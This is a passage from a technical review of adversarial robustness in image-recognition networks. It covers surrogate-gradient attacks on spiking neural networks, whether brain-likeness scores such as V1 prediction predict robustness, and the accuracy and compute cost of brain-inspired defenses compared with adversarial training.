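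However, the protection was slight at standard perturbation budgets. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) lists published results for CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Sharmin's group got 6.3% accuracy under PGD with discretized inputs, and a network trained with crafted input noise got 7.5%, compared with 0.02% for an undefended spiking VGG-11.

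### The missing derivative

Because a spike has no useful derivative, researchers train and attack these networks with a surrogate gradient. A common choice is the slope of an arctangent curve:

g(x) = α / ( 2 · (1 + (π·α·x/2)²) )

Here x is the distance of the potential from the threshold, and α sets how sharply the curve peaks. With α = 2, a neuron at a distance of 0.5 passes back 29% as much gradient as one at the threshold. With α = 10, it passes back less than 2%. A sharper curve is closer to the real jump but loses most of the gradient after a few layers, while a flatter one preserves more of the gradient but gives weight to neurons that no permitted change could flip.

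Designers often test a network with the same surrogate gradient they used to train it, but a surrogate that works well for training may not work well for an attack. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates and found that the choice greatly affected how well Auto-PGD worked. The arctangent surrogate usually produced the strongest attack.

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) ran the same one-step attack at 8/255 on one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 89.5%, changing only the method of computing the gradient. The most effective method cut accuracy to 50.4%, while the least effective left it at 88.8%, a result that would make the network look almost invulnerable.

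### Stronger attacks

In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tested whether spike timing matters in these networks by shuffling the order of every neuron's spikes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than one percentage point. The networks were evidently encoding information in firing rates, so an attacker could ignore individual spikes. The researchers then replaced each neuron with a smooth curve that maps its average input to its firing rate, and computed the gradient through those curves.

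They also used their attack to test the supposed benefit of the leak. They trained six spiking VGG-11 networks with λ from 0.5 to 1, and an ordinary network with coarsely rounded activations. Under the rate-based attack, all six spiking networks were easier to fool than the ordinary one.

Schmolli and colleagues instead use an ensemble of 19 gradient methods, an approach two of them had introduced earlier. As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if every method fails on it. The ensemble helps because different methods succeed on different images. In the one-step test above, the best single method reduced accuracy to 50.4%, and the ensemble reduced it to 41.1%.

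*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) fits the surrogate to the network under attack:

g(v) = 1/(√(2π)·σ) · exp( −(v − θ − b)² / (2σ²) )

σ is the spread of the membrane potentials while the network runs, so widely scattered potentials get a wider curve. The shift b, set to half of σ, corrects for the fact that most potentials lie below the threshold. Without it, the attack would concentrate on neurons that are about to fire and neglect those that already do.

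Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, take this further by giving every neuron its own curve at every time step. During the attack they keep a running average of each neuron's distance from the threshold and set

α = ω / (average distance + γ · average deviation)

where the deviation measures how much the distance varies, and ω and γ are constants. A neuron that stays close to the threshold gets a sharp, accurate curve. One that stays far away gets a flat curve that still passes some gradient. They also designed a version of PGD with momentum and a separate step size for each pixel value, because ordinary PGD was slow to converge on these networks.

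The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255. The first column of results comes from attacks that use the network's training surrogate. Wang's group reports attack success rates, so the accuracies in the last two rows are upper limits.

| Attack | Spiking network | Training surrogate | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-based, one step | VGG-11, undefended | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Ensemble, one step | VGG-16, adversarially trained | 54.8% | 41.1% |
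| Potential-dependent, PGD | ResNet18, adversarially trained | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Adaptive sharpness | SEW-ResNet19, adversarially trained | 24.6% | 11.6% |
| Adaptive sharpness | The same with parallel spiking neurons | 21.5% | 1.4% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, for parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and no fixed threshold. An earlier attack that combined rate and timing information succeeded on only 43% of images, while Wang's attack succeeded on nearly 99%.

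No attack method works best in every test. On an ImageNet transformer with spiking neurons, the rate-based attack succeeded 3% of the time, while PGD with the training surrogate succeeded 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that, in their main CIFAR-10 test, the rate-based and potential-dependent methods did worse than the training surrogate once attacks ran for 100 steps. They suggest that the earlier papers, which used ten steps or fewer, measured an attack's early progress rather than its eventual success. Their own attack was still improving slightly after 1,000 steps, so the figures in the table may fall further.

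Poisson coding has resisted attacks better than direct coding. In Bu's tests on an undefended VGG-11, it kept 37% accuracy under five-step PGD with rate-based gradients, while direct coding kept almost none. But the one-step attack did slightly more damage than the five-step one, which Athalye's group lists as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Wang's group averaged gradients over the random draws and took 50 steps against an adversarially trained network. Their best attack succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 88% for direct coding. Random input still seems to help, though it lowers clean accuracy by seven points and the evidence has the same weakness as for any noisy defense.

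Spikes don't protect networks that take binary input either. Event cameras record changes in brightness, and engineers often convert their output to frames of ones and zeros. An attacker can only flip these values, not adjust them slightly. The attack in the 2025 paper on potential-dependent surrogates uses the gradient only to shortlist values, then flips each one to measure its actual effect on the loss. Once the network makes a mistake, the attack undoes any unnecessary flips. It fooled a spiking ResNet18 on 82 of 100 recordings while changing at most 0.24% of the values.

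An attacker's gradient can also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the spike. Because brains probably don't use standard backpropagation, some designers train networks by sending errors backward through fixed random weights instead. Lin and Sengupta found that these networks look robust if the attacker uses the same random weights to compute the gradient. To fix this, they copy the trained weights into an identical network, compute the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation, and attack the original with the resulting images.

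### Undefended networks that look robust

Luu and Luu (first posted September 2025) reported that SEW-ResNets, a spiking version of ResNet, resisted PGD without any defense. They compared these with SNN-RAT, which used adversarial training and limited how strongly each layer could amplify a change in its input. All the networks were attacked with seven PGD steps at 8/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
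|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-RAT | 92.7% | 22.7% | 69.3% | 11.3% |
| SEW-ResNet50, max pooling | 73.3% | 40.6% | 38.9% | 16.0% |
| SEW-ResNet50, average pooling | 75.3% | 33.3% | 43.4% | 13.4% |

Luu and Luu attribute the result to sparse gradients. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small patch, so the other values get a gradient of zero. Average pooling spreads the gradient over the whole patch. Switching to average pooling removed the zeros at that layer, lowered accuracy under PGD and raised clean accuracy. They say this tradeoff arises because the gradients for the pixels and for the first layer's weights travel back through the same later layers, so zeros there hinder both the attacker and learning.

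The pooling experiment fairly tests whether sparsity matters, but sparsity can't explain most of the numbers. Average pooling recovered only 2 of the 19 points of clean accuracy that separate SEW-ResNet50 from SNN-RAT on CIFAR-10. About 38% of the gradient entries at the pooling layer were zero. If the pixel gradient lost a similar share, a linear attack would weaken about as much as if its budget had dropped from 8/255 to 5/255. In tests by Cekic's group, an ordinary undefended VGG-16 kept only 10% accuracy at 2/255, so weakening the attack that much wouldn't leave an undefended network with 40% accuracy.

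A weak attack is the more likely explanation. Luu and Luu say obfuscated gradients are possible, but take stable gradient sizes as evidence against them. Their attack used the same surrogate gradient as training. Their networks also used *phase coding*, in which each spike counts half as much as one a step earlier, so a pixel value becomes something like a row of binary digits. This resembles thermometer encoding, whose robustness vanished once attackers replaced its discrete steps with a smooth approximation. Wang's attack left an adversarially trained SEW-ResNet19 with at most 12% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, and it would be surprising if a related, undefended network were three times as robust.

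*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons close to their threshold as a key limit on robustness, and its defense targets them. This is plausible because the smallest push in the first table changes the output when the input is 0.52. But those neurons also supply most of the surrogate gradient. Moving them away from the threshold could make a network harder to fool, or only harder to attack with a fixed surrogate, much as saturation did in ordinary networks. Testing the defense with an attack like Wang's, which readjusts its surrogate curves to the new distances from the threshold, could show which of these has happened.

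### Adversarial training and certification

Adversarial training works for spiking networks, but its effectiveness is limited by the strength of the attack used to generate the training examples. Designers usually generate these examples with five to ten PGD steps, using the same surrogate gradient that trains the network. Wang's group argues that this attack is far too weak, which would explain why their adversarially trained networks did so badly against a better one.

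Schmolli and colleagues avoid part of the problem by doing most of the training in an ordinary network, where gradients are exact. They train it adversarially and remove up to 99% of its connections, keeping those that matter most for robustness. They then copy the weights into a spiking network, set each threshold based on the inputs its layer typically receives, and finish with a shorter round of adversarial training on the spiking version. With 90% of connections removed, the converted VGG-16 was 21.1% accurate under Auto-PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 9% for networks trained as spiking networks from the start.

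The team also compared spiking and ordinary networks on TinyImageNet. The table shows the versions with all their connections, which had nearly the same clean accuracy.

| VGG-11 and attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PGD | 57.7% | 39.6% | 23.5% |
| Spiking, rate-based PGD | 58.0% | 34.7% | 16.4% |
| Spiking, ensemble PGD | 58.0% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The ensemble gives the attacker 19 attempts against the spiking network and one against the ordinary network. The extra attempts are partly justified because only the spiking network needs a surrogate gradient. The spiking network also did worse than the ordinary network under the single rate-based attack.

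Results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. At 8/255, the pruned spiking VGG-16 was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network it was made from (21.1% against 19.3%), but at 2/255 it was much less accurate (62.6% against 79.5%). It was also less accurate on clean images. Under Square Attack, which works the same way on both networks, the spiking network was more accurate at 8/255 (36.3% against 32.7%). This is the best evidence that spikes provide some benefit, but it is weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker, because Square Attack was much less effective than Auto-PGD against both networks.

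With stronger adversarial training before conversion, the spiking network reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 40.0% accuracy under ten-step ensemble PGD at 8/255. These results are close to those of the ordinary CNN in the feedback experiments by Huang's group (79.1% and 42.3%), but the accuracy under attack is far below the leaderboard's best, which is over 70%. Schmolli's results predate Wang's attack, which could lower the spiking network's accuracy under attack.

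Certification avoids the surrogate problem because it doesn't depend on an attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports that researchers have extended two certification methods to spiking networks. One of them, *interval bound propagation*, works layer by layer to calculate the lowest and highest values each unit could take under any permitted change to the input, then checks whether the correct class still scores highest in the worst case. In the LIF example, if the steady input must lie between 0.40 and 0.50, the spike train is certain. If it could lie between 0.50 and 0.55, the next layer has to allow for either two spikes or four. One neuron near its threshold can therefore widen the bounds for every layer after it.

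The other method, randomized smoothing, requires many noisy copies of each picture, and a spiking network needs several time steps for each copy. With 1,000 copies and eight steps per copy, one certified answer takes 8,000 steps, which would cancel much of the energy saving that makes spiking networks attractive.

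## Do brain-likeness scores predict adversarial robustness?

Defenses that use noise, inhibition, feedback or spikes each copy one feature of the brain. A brain-likeness score instead measures how closely a whole network's activity matches brain recordings. If higher-scoring networks were reliably harder to fool, designers could aim for a higher score without knowing which feature to copy. Higher scores for V1, the primary visual cortex, do go with greater robustness, at least against very small perturbations. The link is weak for later visual areas, and networks with nearly identical scores can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can disturb them.

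### From recordings to a score

Most scores measure how well a network predicts individual neurons:

1. Researchers record an animal's neurons while it views each picture several times, and run the same pictures through the network.
2. For each neuron, a regression finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces the neuron's average responses to most of the pictures.
3. The same weights predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and the researchers correlate these predictions with the recordings.
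4. They divide by a measure of the neuron's own reliability, since no model can predict random variation.

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong and colleagues (2022) use the formula

score = correlation(predicted, recorded) / √reliability

where reliability measures how well a neuron's responses agree across repeated viewings of the same pictures. The median neuron in their V1 recordings had a reliability of 0.428. For such a neuron, a raw correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40/0.654, or 0.61.

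Brain-Score is a public platform that combines scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT with comparisons of behavior (*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, 2026). Some of its tests don't use regression. One of them checks whether the properties of single units in a network have the same distribution as those of single neurons (*Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer*, 2022).

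A regression can give a high brain-likeness score to a network that relies on different features than the brain does. Suppose a neuron responds to faces, and a faint texture accompanies faces in all the test photographs. A network unit that detects only the texture will predict the neuron's responses to those photographs well, but its predictions will fail if an attacker changes the texture and leaves the face alone.

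### The correlation in V1

Dapello and colleagues scored 30 networks by how much of the variance in the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons each one explained. The monkeys had viewed 450 pictures of textures and noise, 20 times each. The team then attacked every network with PGD under three norms, using the weaker perturbation budgets in the study (1/1020 for L∞). The networks' average accuracy under attack was closely related to their V1 scores, which led the team to build the VOneBlock.

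| Comparison | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 networks | 0.85 | 72% |
| Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | 0.94 | 88% |
| Budgets four times larger | 0.82 | 67% |
| Without the three adversarially trained networks | 0.73 | 53% |

The three adversarially trained ResNet50s explained more V1 variance than any of the other 27 networks, and the attacks hardly affected them. They strengthen the correlation, but it is still high without them, at 0.73. They probably matter more at the larger budgets, where the ordinary networks had almost no accuracy left to compare, so much of the 0.82 correlation must come from the gap between these three networks and the rest.

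Similar V1 scores don't imply similar robustness once perturbations reach the usual size. The VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the V1 variance, in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks. But a VOneNet has almost no accuracy left at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which one of those networks was trained to withstand.

### Adversarial training raises the V1 score

Kong and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.77, across 40 networks, using a different set of recordings from 166 macaque V1 neurons. Fourteen of the networks had some form of robust training, so the difference between robustly trained and ordinary networks could explain more of this correlation than of Dapello's.

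Their paired comparisons are more informative. A ResNet50 and a ResNet18 with adversarial training each predicted V1 significantly better than the same network without it. Here, training for robustness raised the V1 score, whereas designers of brain-inspired defenses hope that making a network more brain-like will make it more robust. The V1 score rose with the L2 budget used in training up to 0.5, then leveled off. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color image, a budget of 0.5 changes each value by about a third of a brightness step. A V1 score can therefore distinguish a fragile network from a slightly robust one, but it can't show how robust a network is beyond that.

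Engineers have used adversarial training to raise brain-likeness scores. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* reports a state-of-the-art Brain-Score for V4 from a transformer trained to withstand both attacks and rotations. Because the two kinds of training were combined, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the score.

Kong's group also tested a theory of why V1 might be robust. Statisticians can break a population's responses into independent directions and rank these by variance. In V1, the variance along the nth direction falls roughly as

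variance ∝ 1/n^α

with α at or slightly above 1. According to the theory, if α is below 1, too much of the response depends on fine detail, and a tiny change to the picture can change the responses without limit. All the networks had values well below 1, and adversarial training usually raised them a little. Across the 40 networks, however, α had a correlation of only 0.36 with robustness. That fell to 0.16, which isn't statistically significant, when the team used a different regression to choose each network's most V1-like layer. The property with the clearest theoretical link to robustness thus predicted it less well than the ordinary V1 score did.

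### The pattern fades in later areas

Adversarial training improves the match to V1 much more than the match to later visual areas. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions. The early layers of the robust networks predicted V1 better, but both kinds of network predicted V2, V4 and IT about equally well.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared how networks and monkey brains separate classes of pictures, without predicting neural responses. For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two. Each picture has a position along that direction, from clearly a car to clearly a plane. They did the same with V4 and IT recordings from monkeys, and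 correlated the two sets of positions after correcting for noise. A high correlation means that the same pictures are easy to classify from both the network's activity and the monkeys' recordings, and the same ones are ambiguous.

Agreement between two monkeys was 0.57, while agreement between the monkeys and 43 ordinary networks averaged only 0.29. Adversarially trained networks matched the monkeys slightly less well than ordinary ones did, although they agreed closely with one another. Adversarial training seems to push networks toward a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. The exact values are uncertain because the study used only 100 neurons from each of two animals, but it provides no evidence that robustness brings a network closer to V4 or IT.

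Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran the broadest test so far in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took 118 networks and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score and attacked every network with AutoAttack, using perturbation budgets of a quarter, a half and one brightness step. A network's average neural score explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy, compared with 72% in Dapello's study. The average behavioral score explained 7% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the other two.

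Some benchmarks correlate with robustness much more strongly than the average. Among the best predictors were benchmarks based on V1 and V2 responses to textures, and tests of whether a network goes by shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Hoak and colleagues describe all of these as measures of texture selectivity, but this is loose, because the shape tests reward networks for choosing the shape. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, a few strong correlations could arise by chance. The V1 result is more credible because Dapello's group had already found it in a smaller set of networks and under a different attack, though apparently with the same recordings.

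Averaging the benchmarks is a problem because they don't all measure the same thing. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared 88 models and found that benchmarks for V4, for IT and for particular properties of V1 tended to agree more within each group than with other benchmarks. A network's overall score can therefore rise without any improvement on the V1 tests that track robustness.

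Hoak's group excluded seven VOneNets because AutoAttack failed to run on them, and suggested that the models' reported robustness may be an overestimate. The failure is poor evidence of that, since Su and Kempe were able to attack a VOneBlock with AutoAttack's randomized version.

### High-scoring models that still break

A brain model can itself be the target of an attack. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, used 14 networks to predict human fMRI responses in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. All 14 predicted responses to new pictures almost equally well. The researchers then searched for a small change to each picture that moved the predicted response as far as possible:

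sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | predicted(x) − predicted(x + δ) |

The attacks mainly used an L2 budget of 5. Spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image, this changes each pixel value by about three brightness steps. People in a pilot test couldn't see the perturbations, but they changed the predicted brain responses drastically, in one case pushing the predicted response to a face well outside its normal range. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. Adversarially trained ResNet50s predicted the fMRI data about as well as the other networks, but their predictions were far more stable under attack.

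Changes that disrupted one ordinary model also had little effect on the others. These models make similar predictions for ordinary photographs but differ in which tiny changes alter those predictions, so they can't all be accurate models of the brain. Prediction scores don't reflect this difference because the test pictures contain no such changes.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite of an adversarial example. A *model metamer* is an image that produces matching activity in a chosen layer of a network to that of a natural picture, whether or not the two look alike to people. To make one, the researchers start with random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until it produces that match. If the natural picture is a photograph of a cat, for example, the network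 then classifies the metamer as a cat too.

People sorted metamers into 16 categories. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks, and many of those images looked like noise. Three of the five networks in the first experiment ranked first, second and fourth on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. Across 26 networks, Brain-Score results for V1, V2, V4 and IT did not correlate significantly with how recognizable the metamers were.

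Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize, but not in proportion to the robustness it gave. Robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73 across all the visual networks, mainly because the adversarially trained ones differed as a group from the rest. Within a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. The team also compared an AlexNet that had a VOneBlock with one that blurs its activity before shrinking it, a standard signal-processing step that prevents false patterns. The two were about equally robust, but the blurring network's metamers were much more recognizable. Humanlike robustness evidently doesn't ensure that people can recognize a network's metamers.

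### How sensitive are real neurons?

McNeal and Ratan Murty treat stability as a sign that a model is brain-like, but they didn't show their altered pictures to anyone in a scanner. Chong Guo and colleagues had already run a related experiment on monkey neurons for *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). Nobody can compute a neuron's gradient, so as a substitute they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to 21 recording sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex and attacked that model with PGD. They showed the monkey the clean and altered pictures, refitted the model to the new responses, and repeated the cycle for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the response changes produced by the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

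To compare neurons with network units, Guo's team divided the largest change in response that an attack could cause by the standard deviation of responses to clean pictures. In an ordinary ResNet50, attacks moved units by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were roughly ten times less sensitive, but units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The true gap between these units and the neurons is probably wider, because the attacks on the neurons relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the units used exact gradients.

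On average, an L2 change of 4 made a picture from a site's least preferred category drive the site as strongly as pictures from its favorite category. At a size of 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favorite category, and they usually still didn't look like members of that category. The smallest change, with an L2 size of 1, affected the neurons even though people detected it only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

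These results complicate the argument for stable brain models. Single IT neurons aren't perfectly stable at a perturbation budget of 5, so an accurate model of them shouldn't be either. Averaged fMRI responses may be steadier, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

These findings also limit what a designer can gain by treating single neurons as the standard. That limit is consistent with the gains from IT co-training, which were measured against ordinary networks. The brain as a whole could still be more robust than its individual neurons. Each of Guo's attacks was built for a single site, and an image change that alters one neuron's response doesn't necessarily alter the responses of the thousands of others that contribute to recognition. Guo's team suggests that IT as a population, or an area that reads its output, may correct such errors. The team also raises the possibility that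 monkey vision isn't robust at all to attacks designed for it. If the correction happens across the population, scores based on predicting neurons one at a time may not capture the property most worth copying.

### What else could produce the correlation

Networks that are better overall could score higher on both brain-likeness and robustness. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found that Brain-Score correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.90 among networks below 70% accuracy, but found no significant correlation above that. Dapello's group adjusted for this by dividing adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy, which strengthened the correlation between V1 similarity and robustness.

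A harder problem is that the networks aren't independent. The 30 networks came from eight families of architecture, and nearly all were trained similarly on the same photographs. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that networks with the same architecture and training data tend to predict the cortex about equally well, so ten ResNets provide much less evidence than ten independent networks would. For 27 independent networks, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.87. Treating each of the eight families as a single observation widens the interval to 0.05 to 0.95.

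Spatial frequency is another possible common cause, since V1 has few neurons tuned to the finest detail and robust networks rely on it less. Kong's group scored how closely each network's preferred frequencies matched those of V1 neurons. This frequency score had a correlation of 0.54 with robustness and 0.66 with the V1 prediction score. From these figures, one can estimate what remains when either factor is held constant:

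| Relationship | Correlation | With the other score held constant |
|---|---|---|
| V1 prediction score and robustness | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Frequency score and robustness | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Frequency preference therefore seems to explain only a small part of the V1 correlation. But the frequency score measures only the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and such a crude measure probably understates how much of the correlation frequency preference explains.

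A different measure of frequency gives the opposite result. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) added noise in narrow frequency bands to see which ones disrupted recognition. People were vulnerable in a band one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest). For 76 networks, the band was 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, and adversarial training widened it further. Adversarial training thus makes the preferences of early units more like V1 but makes the whole network's vulnerability to noise less like a person's. The study also found that three properties of the band explain 66% of the variance in robustness among adversarially trained networks. But those networks were ten versions of one ResNet50, and three arbitrary measurements would explain about a third of the variance among ten networks by chance.

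Only an intervention can show whether raising a brain-likeness score makes a network harder to fool. VOneNets and IT co-training both raised robustness to small perturbations, but VOneNets also add noise, and co-training adds a constraint that may help even when the recordings are shuffled. A cleaner experiment would vary the V1 score while keeping the architecture, training images, noise and clean accuracy fixed. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) offers a partial starting point. It evaluated more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions and found that larger networks and datasets bring behavior closer to people's but won't produce better models of the visual areas. Attacking those networks at budgets up to 4/255 would show whether the V1 correlation holds among networks that differ in known ways.

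## How brain-inspired defenses compare with adversarial training in strength and cost

Engineers use adversarial training because it gives the most reliable protection at standard perturbation budgets, and a higher V1 score is a side effect. A brain-inspired defense could still be worthwhile if it needs much less compute, protects against more kinds of input changes, or makes an adversarially trained network more robust.

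### The current records

The top network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and the top ImageNet network keeps 62.1% at up to 4/255, both under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set both records by adding a filtering step to networks that other groups had trained adversarially. Without that step, the networks scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 59.6% on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest leaderboard entries date from 2024.

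The underlying CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to make about 300 million more. Training processed 500 million samples and took over 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs).

The highest ImageNet score, 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, comes from a model that isn't on the leaderboard. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained this model, a vision transformer with a billion weights, on more than a billion captioned web images.

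Further gains on CIFAR-10 will be expensive. Bartoldson's group fitted the results of their training runs with the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. The formula helped them find a network with less than a third of the previous record holder's weights that beat it by about one point for the same training compute. But it also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

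People may score only about 90% on this test, so even a perfect copy of human vision might do no better at 8/255. Three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. Some of the attacked images had become ambiguous or looked like a different animal. The team judged 727 of them invalid, and excluding those raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human estimate is uncertain because the sample was tiny and the attack targeted the network rather than the people.

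### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson's group also counted the extra computation, using one forward pass through the network as the unit. Ordinary training takes about 3 units per image, 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass. Their adversarial training takes 27:

- *The attack, 21 units.* Each of the ten PGD steps needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels, which costs only 1 because it skips the gradients for the weights. The attack also needs one pass on the clean image.
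- *The update, 6 units.* The loss compares the network's output on the clean and attacked images, so this stage costs twice as much as usual.

That makes each training step take nine times as much computation, and the larger networks and datasets that robust training benefits from add more. Wang and Li's group reduces the computation by doing most of its training on small images with one-step attacks, then finishing with full-size images and three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut computation by about three quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%.

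Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 leaderboard models with ordinary networks of the same design or, in about half of the comparisons, a related design because no exact match was available. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, where all the matches were exact.

Adversarial training also protects less well against kinds of change the network didn't train on. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points for ten leaderboard models when it takes the worst result over several norms. Scale seems to help. The billion-weight transformer trained only on L∞ attacks, yet it beat the previous best L2 and L1 results for networks trained that way by about 14 and 13 points. On common corruptions, the adversarially trained ImageNet network in the R-Blur study was barely better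 than an ordinary one.

### The defenses side by side

The table gives one result for each family of brain-inspired defenses. A dagger marks networks that also had adversarial training. The "Standard test" column shows whether the dataset and budget match the leaderboard's. Rows marked "no" can't be compared with the first two rows.

| Defense | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried | Dataset and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy lost | Training cost | Cost per answer | Standard test |
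|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.3% | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 points on average | About 9 times ordinary | 1 pass | Yes |
| Adversarial training | 62.1% | ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points on average | Several times ordinary | 1 pass | Yes |
| Simulated retina and V1 (EVNet) | 3.0% | ImageNet, 4/255 | 5.0 points | Slightly above ordinary | 1 pass plus front end | Yes |
| Noise after wavelet filters | 24.8% | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30.3 points | About ordinary | 1 pass | Yes |
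| Co-training on monkey IT | 20.9 points above baseline | Object pictures, 0.001 | 3.0 points in the monkey V1 study | About double in the mouse study, plus recordings | 1 pass | No |
| Foveation (R-Blur) | 17.2%, averaged over budgets | ImageNet, up to 2/255 | 9.8 points | About ordinary, plus a gaze model | 5 passes plus gaze model | No |
| Normalization and competition | 21.5% | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.2 points | About ordinary | 1 pass | No |
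| Generative feedback (CNN-F)† | 48.9% | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.4 points more than adversarial training alone | Above adversarial training | About 5 passes | Yes |
| Spiking network† | 40.0% | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy of 83.2% | Two rounds of adversarial training | 1 pass per time step | Yes |

The table leaves out three scores above 70%, from the noise method DIGN, the diffusion classifier with its cleanup stage, and the network of rotating units. Each method needs to be tested against a stronger attack before its score is good evidence of robustness.

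No defense in the table comes close to the records without adversarial training, but differences in network size exaggerate the gap. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* used the same small CNN throughout, and the wavelet network's worst score of 24.8% was close to the adversarially trained network's 26.2%, though the wavelet network's clean accuracy was 12 points lower. That is a respectable result for a defense trained without attacks, but nobody has shown that it improves with scale, as adversarial training does.

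### A worked cost comparison

A fixed front end is cheap but not free. The VOneBlock's simple and complex channels use 768 filters in all, each covering 25 × 25 pixels at 56 × 56 positions, so the block needs

768 × 625 × 3,136 ≈ 1.5 billion multiplications

per image. ResNet50 needs about 4.1 billion, so the front end adds roughly 0.4 of a forward pass. Training doesn't have to send gradients back through it, because its filters never change.

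Suppose each network trains for 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, or 128 million images counting repeats, and then processes a billion queries. The table shows the number of forward passes through the main network.

| Method | Per training image | Per answer | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary training with a V1 front end | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
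| Ordinary training, five views per image | 3 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 27 | 1 | 4.5 |

Adversarial training takes a lot of extra compute once, during training, while a defense that processes each image five times takes extra compute for every answer. The two use the same total compute when the number of answers reaches six times the number of training images, or about 770 million here. A widely used system would pass that point quickly. The front end uses less compute than adversarial training until about 7.6 billion answers.

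Adversarial training can also take much less compute than this. A one-step attack takes 2 passes and an ordinary update takes 3, so training takes 5 passes per image, less than double the usual 3. Using five views per image then takes more total compute after only 64 million answers. Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with this fast kind of adversarial training, which was still far more accurate under attack. The compute needed for adversarial training is therefore a weaker argument for brain-inspired defenses than it first appears, at least at small budgets.

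### Learning from a robust teacher

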